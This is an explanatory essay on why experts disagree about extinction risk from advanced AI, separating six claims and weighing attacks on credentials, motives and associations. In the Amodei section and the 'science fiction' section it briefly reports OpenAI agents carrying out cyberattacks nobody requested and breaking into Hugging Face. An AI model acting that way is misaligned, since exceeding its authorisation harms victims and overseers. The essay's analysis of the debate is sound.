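# Expert Disagreement About the Dangers of Advanced AI, and How to Weigh Critics Who Call the Worry Fringe

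## What exactly do experts disagree about?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether the systems they are building could one day kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humans. Some put the chance above one in ten, while others put it at effectively zero, and several prominent critics regard the people who worry about it as a fringe movement. Readers who cannot check the technical arguments have to decide whom to believe. This is harder when they see the dispute as a single yes-or-no question, because people who seem to be on opposite sides are often answering different questions.

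### The basic terms

Advanced AI here means systems that do most intellectual work better than the best human experts, though there is no standard definition. For a survey of AI experts, Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, used systems "better at STEM research than the best human scientists" (STEM is science, technology, engineering and mathematics). Writers often reserve the word superintelligence for a system far beyond humans at nearly everything. The worry is mostly about such future systems. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent but described the current risk as low.

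Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Developers train modern systems on examples and rewards and cannot simply write the goals in. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, quoted on the blog I'd Rather Be Writing, argues that nobody really understands how to give an AI specific goals. He says developers have added a surface tendency to comply and trusted that the systems are too dumb for mistakes to count. This might matter, he argues, because the systems are quickly getting smarter, and greater intelligence let humans displace chimpanzees.

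Extinction-level risk is the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. The second half of that definition is vague. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks what could be similarly bad, and complains that "AI" is too loose a word for so grave a subject. He has a point, since estimates of the risk can depend heavily on which outcomes are counted. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, gave a 20 per cent probability that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI being built. He gave 46 per cent for the broader outcome that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future in the same period.

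Figures like these are called "p(doom)", meaning a person's own probability that AI will cause extinction or something comparable. They express beliefs and have not been checked against a record of past extinctions. People who quote them do not always mean the same outcome or deadline.

### Six claims

What people call "the AI risk debate" contains at least six claims, here in rough order of strength:

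1. Advanced AI could in principle be dangerous on this scale.
2. The possibility deserves serious research.
3. The chance is at least a few per cent.
4. Reducing it should be a top global priority.
5. Disaster is likely or nearly certain by default, that is, if developers carry on much as they do now.
6. Development should be slowed or stopped.

Even claim 1 has opponents. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, defends the premise behind it by noting that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has been more intelligent than the last. He grants that progress will level off somewhere but sees no compelling reason for it to do so just short of human intelligence. Pinker, a cognitive psychologist, replies that intelligence is not a quantity of power that one can extrapolate from animals to people to machines. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems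 and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander's argument supports the possibility of machines smarter than people but doesn't show that they would be dangerous. Pinker's objection weakens the higher claims more than claim 1, since a machine with uneven abilities could still be good at the things that would make it dangerous.

Some people who think the alarm is excessive also support Claim 2. In Field's survey, 77 per cent of experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those figures add up to 120 per cent, so at least about a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, because a person can think a danger is exaggerated and still want somebody to look into it.

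The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts the first two claims but not claim 3. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) presumes that superintelligent machines will arrive eventually, and he thinks people should take AI risk seriously. He rejects the extinction scenario because, in his view, nobody has explained with any sophistication how a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting humans gone to killing all of them.

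Claim 4 is a comparison, so a probability alone can't establish it. Benthall sets out a standard formula in which risk is the product of the hazard, what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that is. If all future human lives are exposed, the product can be large even when the hazard is improbable. Benthall accepts that the exposure would be enormous, but he holds that more mundane losses are far more likely. Someone who reasons this way can regard extinction as possible and still put other problems first. Many well-known researchers do accept claim 4. In 2023, hundreds of them signed a one-sentence statement to that effect, which gave no probability and didn't call for a pause.

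### The book that stands for claim 5

The best-known defence of claim 5 is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the alignment problem. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) summarises their thesis as "the default outcome of building superhuman AI is that we lose control of it". The book's central sentence, which the ethics site Ethics Unwrapped reproduces, is a conditional about what follows if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques".

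The *if* is easy to overlook. Leaving aside disasters from weaker systems, a person's overall p(doom) is roughly the chance that someone builds superintelligence in this way multiplied by the chance of disaster if they do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person puts the chance of building it at 90 per cent and the chance of disaster if it is built at 10 per cent. Another thinks governments will almost certainly step in, and so puts the chance of building it at 10 per cent, but the chance of disaster if it is built at 90 per cent. Both report a p(doom) of 9 per cent and both accept claim 3, but only the second accepts claim 5. Yudkowsky and Soares also dislike the single figure. On *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page of the book's website that also collects estimates from Christiano and many others, they ask for several probabilities, each assuming a different response by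 society. They call the single number defeatist because it doesn't distinguish a disaster nobody can prevent from one that people could prevent but won't.

A reviewer for Lawfare, a publication on law and security, found the thesis unproven because it depends on three questions the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. Doubt about any of them lowers the conditional probability, but not to zero, and many worried people hold that intermediate view. Alexander's estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity, for example, range from one in five to one in three (Pinker, 2026, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*), which is well past claim 3 but well short of "nearly certain".

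### From a probability to a policy

It is tempting to go straight from claim 3 to claim 6. If there is even a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, surely the work should stop? Yudkowsky and Soares think so, and write that 5 per cent is far above the level that would justify shutting down the whole field at once. But the inference has more premises than it seems to. Let *p* be the chance of disaster if development continues at its present pace and *q* the chance if it slows. Let *L* be the loss in a disaster and *C* the cost of the delay, such as medical cures that arrive later. On a simple expected-value view, slowing is worthwhile when

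(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*.

Claim 3 concerns only *p*. If slowing leaves the danger unchanged, then *q* equals *p* and the left side is zero, however large the loss. So a supporter of claim 6 has to believe that someone would use the extra time to make AI safer, and that less careful rivals would not take the lead. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, stresses the problem of rivals. Yudkowsky and Soares need a strong version of the premise about rivals, because if one project anywhere is enough to kill everyone, a halt has to hold everywhere. A supporter must also believe the delay is worth its downsides, though most people will find that the easiest premise to accept if the delay might prevent extinction.

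Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, shows that someone can believe AI might destroy humanity without believing that its development should be slowed. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) gives his estimate of the chance that AI could destroy humanity as 10 to 25 per cent. Yet Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment and nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. He now wants a slower pace, a change that did not require him to raise his old estimate. He changed his mind because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because, in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He also thinks current models are now rich enough to learn from.

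Even so, Amodei accepts only the milder half of claim 6. He says that pacing does not mean halting, and that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over authoritarian rivals allows. The 1,386 employees of AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked for even less. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, so that the option exists. Yudkowsky and Soares want an immediate halt. All of them could answer yes to "should AI slow down?" in an opinion poll.

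A person can also accept claim 6 without accepting claim 3. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google who signed the employees' statement, commented that AI may progress far more quickly than societies and states can adapt. Someone could share that concern and still think extinction absurd.

### Who is on which side

Risk-focused groups are organisations and communities whose main purpose is to study or reduce extinction-level risk, such as MIRI, the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute. They disagree with one another. Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, distinguishes MIRI from "incrementalists", who prefer a moderate message that keeps them on good terms with industry and government. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) thought experts in the field disagreed widely enough that it was worth asking 17 of them which views were consensus, contested or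 fringe.

A second group, which includes Hubinger and Amodei, shares the worry but works at the companies building the technology. Semafor reported in January 2026 that Amodei has warned against both "doomerism" and dismissiveness. He regards disaster as plausible but not inevitable.

Some critics think the danger is not real. Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, considers the probability effectively zero and has attacked risk-focused researchers for years. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, calls the extinction warning nonsense, according to Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026).

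Other critics object mainly that talk of extinction distracts from harm already under way. The science writer Philip Ball does not want to argue about probabilities. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he says the real counter-argument concerns the framing, which he thinks the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. Marcus both rejects the extinction scenario and blames "doomer" talk for drawing investment to the AI companies and concentrating power in them. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li is less combative, but she includes misinformation, disruption of work, bias and invasions of privacy among catastrophic risks to society. She and Yudkowsky may therefore interpret a survey question about "catastrophic risk" differently.

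Press guides tend to oversimplify these disagreements. *Doomers and boosters* (2026), an AFP guide published by eNCA, groups Amodei and Yudkowsky together as "doomers", although Amodei runs a leading AI company and Yudkowsky wants such companies to stop. McQue's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) is more accurate in describing a range of competing voices rather than two opposing sides.

### What "fringe" can describe

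Calling a view fringe means judging that a field doesn't take it seriously, but the view may still be true. People also call groups fringe, or the methods a group uses to reach its views, so it matters which of these the speaker means.

The statement "AI risk is a fringe idea" has no clear meaning until the speaker says which claim from the list above they mean. Claim 5 could be a minority opinion among AI researchers while claim 2 is commonplace.

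Much of the harshest language is about groups. eNCA reports that opponents of regulation in Silicon Valley speak of a well-financed doomsday "cult", and ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* describes "strange but influential subcultures". Such descriptions might be fair accounts of how a community lives, talks and raises money, but they don't establish whether people outside it share its opinion. Some outsiders do share it on claim 3. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that underlies modern AI and spent his career in universities and at Google, called Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent "not unreasonable", as Ball reports with some dismay.

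Other complaints are about method. In *More Was Possible*, Collier faults Yudkowsky and Soares for examples that don't quite make sense and premises they never fully explain. Yudkowsky and Soares, in turn, complain that people in Silicon Valley trade p(doom) figures "like baseball cards". A weak argument gives no reason to believe its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true, and someone else may have a better argument for it. The critic in Transformer's *Book Review*, for example, believes the world is creeping closer to danger but still thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's book fails.

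A judgment about one target therefore doesn't settle the others, and careful critics judge each separately. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, some commentators tried to discredit him as a junior employee or a political operative. Marcus thinks the prediction is wrong, but he defended Coxon against those attacks and pointed out that someone with about three years inside OpenAI and Anthropic can testify to what people there believe.

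## How do the two sides attack each other's credibility?

Much of the public argument is about the people involved, with little about the machines. Critics question the training, motives and sanity of those who warn of extinction, while defenders of the warnings question what their critics have read and who pays them. Only some of these attacks are informative. A fair test is whether people would make the same attack if the claim were true. If they would, the attack gives no reason to reject the claim, even if it describes the person accurately.

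### From crackpots to villains

Scott Alexander recalled in 2015 that when he became interested in AI risk, around 2007, people told him to come back when anyone besides "random Internet crackpots" believed in it. Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk later publicly expressed concern. People then objected that none of them was an AI researcher, and Alexander replied with a list of AI researchers who took the subject seriously.

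In 2023 hundreds of experts, along with the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, so critics could hardly say that no expert took the risk seriously. The day after it was published, Sara Hooker, who ran the non-profit research lab Cohere for AI, made a narrower point. She told VentureBeat that extinction had been a "fringe topic" at a large machine learning conference earlier that month, and that the few researchers who talked about it there felt marginalised.

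Hooker was describing what a field works on, which is a poor guide to what its members believe. Researchers go to conferences to present results, and hardly anyone has results about systems that don't exist yet. The programme would probably have looked much the same if half the attendees had been privately worried. Hooker also wasn't rejecting claim 2. She said it was good for some people to work on long-term risks, but she thought their number was out of proportion to anyone's ability to estimate the danger.

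In autumn 2026, US defence officials attacked the effective altruism (EA) movement as a whole. EA grew up after 2009 around the idea that people should use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can, and many of its adherents went to work on AI safety at the leading companies. In September, after Coxon's warning had spread online, the US Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and a senior Pentagon official called the movement's ideology "dangerous". *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes such attacks as a way to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. The article also cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

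People now attack these circles largely because they have influence. In *EA Safety*, the blogger Rao (2026) writes that he has known them for almost twenty years and used to find them easy to ignore. He says they have since grown from a personal blog into institutions too consequential to ignore. Their influence is different from their standing among AI researchers, which neither an opinion poll nor a Pentagon slogan measures.

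### Credentials

In an interview published in the French newspaper Libération on 4 October 2026, Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning and emeritus professor at Berkeley, said that many of the young people who talk this way at AI companies "aren't really engineers" (Cerf, 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). He said they come from philosophy or the humanities and have never worked where people build real products with discipline. Cerf then asked him about Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun. Jordan granted that Bengio does practical work on safety. His first complaint about Hinton was that Hinton had never created a company offering real services to real people.

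Someone who has shipped products probably knows how systems fail in use. It's less clear that this experience helps anyone judge whether a future system could escape control, and requiring it would rule out many professors on both sides.

Alexander used a more academic filter for his 2015 list, admitting full professors with many highly cited papers and respected scientists in industry. Citation counts show how often other researchers use someone's work, so they are decent evidence of skill with the methods of the time. But they can't settle a dispute among the most decorated researchers, and of the three who shared that Turing Award, only LeCun is not deeply concerned. Attacking a young employee's credentials has some force if his job is the only reason to listen to him, but it does very little to discredit his claim once people with the best credentials in the field make it too.

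### Motives and money

LeCun said in an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism. But anyone who believes a disaster is coming will have an agenda to prevent it, so his remark would be just as true if the people he criticizes were right about the danger.

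*‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia said it made no sense to him that the people building AI should be the ones predicting the end of the world, so they must have ulterior reasons. He added that he didn't know what those were. He left out the possibility that they believe the prediction and expect others to build the technology anyway. *The death of humanity* (Messer, 2026) asserts outright that everyone selling the extinction story "is selling you something".

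Suppose one side has found a real motive behind the other's testimony. If a disinterested researcher would issue a warning with probability 0.6 when the danger is real and 0.1 when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.1, or 6, and a listener who hears the warning should multiply the odds of danger by 6. Now suppose the researcher's salary depends on warning people, which raises the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.6. The ratio drops to 1.5. A stronger motive would bring it closer to 1, at which point the warning is worthless as evidence. The warning would be evidence of safety only if the ratio fell below 1, which would require the researcher to be more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is.

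The motives that critics attribute to the companies also conflict. Jordan thinks the companies want attention, and that "we're saving humanity" will become an excuse for missed targets once they have shareholders to answer to. LeCun calls the same talk "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". If he is right, profit explains rather little of it. Huang says the companies want relief from existing laws, a claim that could at least be checked against their proposals. Hong reports that Amodei has proposed independent safety evaluators and international cooperation. Those sound like added burdens, but a company could ask for them and for legal protection too.

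Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning pioneer at Oregon State University, made a more careful version of the funding argument in the same 2023 article that quoted Hooker. He pointed out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Center for AI Safety and similar organisations get their money by convincing donors that the danger is real. He didn't question their sincerity, and the argument holds even if they are sincere. An organisation that decided the risk was negligible would lose its donors and probably close, so the groups that survive will be those still warning of danger, whether or not it is real. This is a good reason to give little weight to the fact that such groups exist and agree. Critics make a related point about the AI Impacts survey of researchers, because the survey's funders include people worried about AI. Dietterich applied the same reasoning to himself, saying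 that researchers like him get grants by convincing governments and companies that better AI will bring benefits.

It isn't obvious whether financial ties to AI companies lead people to overstate the danger or understate it. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, complains that the effective altruism movement has grown too close to the AI companies, which is a reason to expect it to criticize them less. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, expects Anthropic's stock market listing to bring the movement billions of dollars. People with a stake in an AI company lose money if their warnings lead a government to slow it down. Jordan mocks young employees who resign in protest, saying they have given up nothing because they already hold stock options. But if the options are in the company they are warning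 about, the warning could still cost them money.

Money also can't explain where the belief came from. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and one of the movement's fiercest critics, recalled at a public event that over a decade earlier the people who thought this way "were fringe", and that many in the field laughed even at Elon Musk for such talk (transcript in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*). People had little to gain then from worrying about superintelligence, though money may well influence who gets hired and heard today.

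### Guilt by association

LeCun also told Forlini that Amodei's sister Daniela, the president of Anthropic, is married to Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder aligned with effective altruism that is now called Coefficient Giving. Amodei denies being an effective altruist, but LeCun doesn't believe him.

If Amodei and Karnofsky both say that AI is dangerous, their family tie is a reason not to count them as two independent witnesses, but it is no reason to count them as less than one. People who marry into each other's families, fund each other's work and read the same blogs tend to agree for reasons that have nothing to do with the evidence. The same applies to any close circle, including sceptical ones.

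Critics also try to discredit the movement by linking it to disgraced people. Torres, a philosopher who used to belong to it and now calls it "a dangerous cult", begins the case against it with Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist who committed an enormous fraud. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, answers that members of the movement universally condemned the fraud, and that every large movement contains people who do evil things. Both points are true, but the movement offers its judgment to the world and misjudged one of its own heroes, so a reader may fairly trust it less about people and institutions. It's hard to see how the episode bears on whether engineers can control a superintelligent machine.

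Critics also attack researchers over who funds their organisations. *Against TESCREALISM* objects to an attack on the researcher Luke Muehlhauser for having worked at an organisation that takes money from the investor Peter Thiel. It argues that, by the same logic, a donation from Thiel to the Red Cross would make everyone there bad. This rebuts the idea that a bad donor makes an organisation's staff bad, but it doesn't address the worry that donors influence what an organisation studies.

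Sometimes the association isn't even accurate. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, objects that outsiders judge effective altruism by its loudest minority. The movement is now better known for predicting doom than for paying for bednets, but she writes that many members, including some who work in AI safety, don't share the prediction. If so, membership is weak evidence of what someone thinks about extinction, let alone of whether they are right.

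### States of mind

LeCun's harshest remarks were about mental health. He said that effective altruists inside AI companies suffer from "paranoia", that Amodei is "completely deluded", and that people were apparently "having mental issues". The last remark has some basis. At about the same time, the Financial Times reported that some staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute had sought counselling, taken time off or spoken publicly about their distress because they feared their work could cause serious harm.

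In that report, though, the fear came before the distress. One would expect distress in people who sincerely think they may be helping to cause a catastrophe, whether or not they are. The report is stronger evidence against Huang's suspicion of ulterior motives than against the belief itself, because people rarely need counselling over a claim they make only to sell something. Calling them "deluded" assumes that the belief is false, so it can't be evidence for that.

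A milder charge would deserve more attention. Frightened people who work and socialise together may read ambiguous evidence as threatening and stop listening to objections. To support this charge, a critic would need to identify specific evidence that the group misread and outsiders read correctly.

Some critics also claim scientific support for the diagnosis. In May 2026 a speaker on the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 said there was a "scientific consensus" that this sort of thing is "cuckoo". Field's survey doesn't point to one, since more than three-quarters of the experts in it thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the speaker meant only that near-certain doom is a minority view, they may have a case, but that is a much weaker claim than calling it "cuckoo".

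### "Science fiction"

Calling something science fiction is a serious objection if it means that nobody has described a believable route from present machines to the feared ones, but not if it only means that novelists thought of it first. Jordan uses the phrase constantly, mostly as mockery, but he gives reasons when he applies it to Hinton. As Jordan understands it, Hinton's argument is that scientists have worked out how the brain works, engineers can reproduce it in silicon and make as many copies as they like, and pooling what the copies learn will produce something like exponential growth. Jordan finds none of these steps credible.

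This argument is far more useful than a remark about paranoia, because a reader can check each step. The claim to have understood the brain looks doubtful, but the claim about copying looks much safer than Jordan allows, since anyone can copy a computer program. The danger also doesn't obviously depend on the brain, because a machine that learned in a different way could still outdo people at the things that matter.

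The charge of science fiction also fit the facts better in 2015 than it does now. Sceptics kept saying then that AI was nowhere near human intelligence and had no obvious path to it, and Alexander agreed. Amodei now says AI has begun to speed up its own development. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Jordan and LeCun both blamed bad engineering, so they were disputing the cause of a real event.

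### What defenders do in return

Defenders often complain that critics haven't read the arguments. Gebru gave this complaint some support when she said at the Truthdig event that she reads this literature only when she absolutely has to. How much that matters depends on what she is claiming. Someone can show that a hiring program discriminates against women without reading about superintelligence, but describing what a school of thought believes does require reading its work carefully. Brennan accuses Torres of failing to do this by treating philosophers' thought experiments as if they were plans. But Torres spent years inside the movement, so ignorance can't fully explain the hostility. Defenders can also easily take the complaint too far by accepting only agreement as proof that someone has understood an argument, which would disqualify every critic.

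They can also point to commercial interests. Nvidia supplies the chips that much of the industry uses, and its market value has jumped with demand for AI, as Hong notes in reporting Huang's attack. LeCun has a new company, AMI Labs. The same reasoning about motives applies here. Huang had a commercial reason to call the warnings irresponsible whether or not they are, so his saying it should move a reader very little, but his motive isn't evidence that extinction is more likely. The suspicion is weaker for LeCun, because journalists were quoting him as a sceptic in 2015, long before AMI Labs existed.

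Both sides also use long lists of names. Alexander drew up his because articles on the subject kept quoting the same few sceptics. It refutes the claim that no real AI researcher takes the danger seriously, since one counterexample is enough, but it is weak evidence for anything more. It names a dozen people from a field of thousands, chosen because of what they had said, so it can't be used to estimate what share of the field agrees. It also mixes several claims. Alexander would include someone for having written a book about the singularity (the moment when machines begin to improve themselves beyond human control) or merely for saying that the matter deserved study. The list includes Hans Moravec, who welcomes intelligent machines as humanity's heirs, and Alan Turing, who died in 1954. Critics' lists have the same faults. The VentureBeat article that quoted Hooker cited several sceptical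 researchers and reported their impression, which was not based on a count, that most of the field was not much concerned.

The most slippery move is to argue for claim 5 but defend claim 1 or 2 when someone objects. A passage from Alexander's essay, reprinted in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015, for the Future of Life Institute), shows how modest the fallback position can be. Alexander describes the positions of the "skeptics" and the "believers" in almost the same words. Both hold that a couple of bright people should start work on the problem, and that nobody should panic or try to ban AI research. He adds that the leaders of the AI risk movement agreed that anyone demanding bans was an idiot.

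This may have been a fair account of 2015, and it suggests that the two camps overlapped on claim 2. It isn't an accurate account of 2026, when Yudkowsky and Soares want an immediate halt. They have been open about that, so critics can't fairly accuse them of hiding behind the weaker claim. But anyone who uses the old passage today to show that the worry is uncontroversial is treating agreement on claim 2 as agreement on claims 5 and 6.

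Keeping a conclusion when the evidence shifts isn't always evasive. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* describes people who now think they may have a little more time before AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most of what people can) but feel no less urgency. One of them says that AGI at any point in the next thirty years would still be a huge deal and that a lot of people should be working on it. That is a reasonable defence of claim 2, but it would be a bad defence of an emergency measure that made sense only if the danger were two years away.

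### Drawing the line around science

In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn named much of this behaviour "boundary-work". Scientists describe science in whatever way puts their rivals outside it, which wins them authority and funding or protects their independence. One of his examples was John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who campaigned for public support of science. Tyndall stressed that science was practical and rested on observation when he contrasted it with religion, but that it was theoretical and sought knowledge for its own sake when he contrasted it with the work of engineers and mechanics. Both descriptions were fair enough, and he chose between them according to the rival he was facing.

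Jordan treats only people who build products as credible experts, a standard that excludes the philosophers and, if stretched, Hinton. Dietterich contrasted the "extremely vague" warnings about extinction with his own community's concrete advances. Those who defend the worry are also selective about expertise when it suits them. Alexander included only the most prestigious researchers on his list, claiming the authority of a field whose members had been ridiculing his side.

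Gieryn's idea of boundary-work explains why the qualifications for being heard keep changing, and why the quarrel gets worse when there is something to win. In 2023 Hooker and Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, both complained that talk of extinction was drawing attention and resources away from the harm deployed systems already do. But identifying boundary-work does not settle who is right. Gieryn also studied the fight over phrenology, the practice of reading character from the shape of the skull. Anatomists in nineteenth-century Edinburgh worked hard to keep it out of science. They had their own positions to protect, but phrenology was still false. An outsider who notices that a scientist is defending territory learns something about the scientist's interests, but would still need to look at the evidence to know whether the boundary is in the right place.

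### The critique from AI ethics

The most developed attack on risk-focused groups comes from AI ethics, a field concerned mainly with harms from existing systems, such as bias. Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to radically enhance human beings, and extropians, singularitarians and cosmists extend that ambition to superhuman minds and space settlement. Rationalists try to improve their own reasoning. Longtermists hold that the effects of present actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

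In their 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argue that the drive to build AGI has its roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. At the Truthdig event, they said that eugenicists who wanted to breed a better population went on to develop transhumanism, which aimed to transcend humanity altogether. Ben Goertzel, a leading cosmist who wanted to create minds beyond the human, co-wrote the first book on AGI in 2007. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has ties to nearly every movement in the acronym TESCREAL, and his institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Gebru and Torres conclude that eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes persist in the movement to build AGI, and that its systems harm marginalised groups while the language of "safety" helps its leaders avoid accountability.

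The family tree gets most of the attention, but I expect a sceptical reader to find the rest of the argument harder to dismiss.

Gebru and Torres argue, roughly, that the people who expect AI to bring paradise and the people who expect it to kill everyone both believe that AGI is coming and matters more than anything else. Some of those who feared it most helped to pay for it, and Gebru points to the hundreds of millions of dollars that Anthropic received from effective altruists. Engineers can test a system built for a defined task because they know what it is supposed to do, but they have no such standard for a system meant to do everything. Gebru and Torres therefore urge researchers to stop trying to build AGI and to build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols. This argument doesn't depend on anyone being a eugenicist, and a person who accepts claim 1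 could agree with all of it.

Brennan concedes that people as opposed as Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delaying AI will lead to deaths, share unusual assumptions, such as that human minds aren't special and that the future will get very strange very soon. An outsider may need a word for that. But Brennan objects that Torres writes as if anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs holds them all, when plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to transcend humanity. *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* defends the label with an imagined party in Silicon Valley, where one guest combines an intelligence explosion, a utopia on Earth and the colonisation of the universe. Such guests no doubt exist, but Brennan's point is that people often hold some of these beliefs without the others.

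The eugenics argument is also weak because a bad origin doesn't make a claim false. Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher were all eugenicists, and modern statistics rests heavily on their work. Origins are more relevant to values. If somebody ranks extinction above all other problems because of the trillions of people who might live in the far future, it is fair to ask where that way of valuing lives came from and whom it neglects. Claim 4 depends partly on such values, unlike claims 1 and 3. Brennan says the real disagreement is factual, because anyone who thought AI might kill everyone within thirty years would worry about it whatever their philosophy. That seems right for most people, but it gives too little attention to those who think the chance is tiny and prioritize the risk anyway.

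Whom a critic attacks doesn't reliably show what the critic believes about the dangers of AI. Torres, for example, should not be counted among the people who think AI is safe. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is a strong form of claim 6. In October 2026, *Could AI-Assisted Hackers Shut Down the Internet?* (Torres, 2026) described the early stages of a "potentially catastrophic" wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks.

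## Who counts as an expert on this question?

Michael Jordan would listen to people who have built products, and Scott Alexander drew up his list from highly cited professors. Both tests pick out skilled people, but neither measures how well they can judge whether AI could cause human extinction. Anyone who wants to rely on experts here first has to decide what expertise on this question would be.

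The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, discusses the general problem of a listener who hears two apparent experts contradict each other and knows too little to check either. He defines experts by truth rather than reputation, as people who hold many more true beliefs about a subject than most people do and can work out true answers to new questions in it. He also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert only has to know the state of the evidence and what prominent researchers make of it. Plenty of people are experts on AI risk in the weaker sense, because they know the arguments and the standard replies. Nobody has shown that they are experts in the stronger sense, since nobody can yet check an answer to the main question.

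### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five things a layperson can use to choose between rival experts:

1. the arguments they give, and how well they answer each other's
2. how many other experts agree with each of them
3. what other experts think of their competence, including their formal credentials
4. their interests and biases
5. their track records.

The first is harder to use than it sounds. A layperson usually can't check an expert's premises, but can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman treats this as a sign of greater knowledge, but a fallible one, because a practised debater can look better informed than he is. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks the sign is of little use in the disputes where people most need it. He argues that in debates about climate change, well-prepared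 debaters will always outperform genuine experts unless the experts are skilled debaters too. The sign may be slightly more useful for AI risk, because some of the disputed premises concern politics and human behaviour, which ordinary readers know something about.

Counting the experts on each side works only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose expert X believes a claim *H*, and expert Y then agrees. The likelihood ratio for the two opinions together is

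If two experts, X and Y, both believe a hypothesis *H*, the strength of their combined evidence for it is [P(X believes *H* | *H* true) / P(X believes *H* | *H* false)] × [P(Y agrees | X believes *H*, *H* true) / P(Y agrees | X believes *H*, *H* false)]. The first ratio compares how likely X is to believe *H* if it is true with how likely X is to believe it if it is false. The second makes the same comparison for Y's agreement, given that X believes *H*.

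The second fraction measures how much more likely Y is to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. If the first fraction is 3 and Y investigated separately and just as well, the second is also 3, and the two opinions together multiply the odds of *H* by 9. If Y agrees with X 80 per cent of the time whether X is right or wrong, the second fraction is 0.8/0.8, or 1, and Y's agreement adds nothing, nor would that of a thousand more followers like Y. Goldman concludes that a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of one another.

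Someone who learned a claim from another person can still add evidence by agreeing with it. Goldman gives the case of someone who hears another person's reasons, looks for flaws that person never considered, and accepts the claim only after failing to find a fatal one. So even if worried people all read the same few books and blogs, their agreement adds evidence if they seriously tried to refute what they read. The same goes for sceptics who picked up their scepticism from colleagues.

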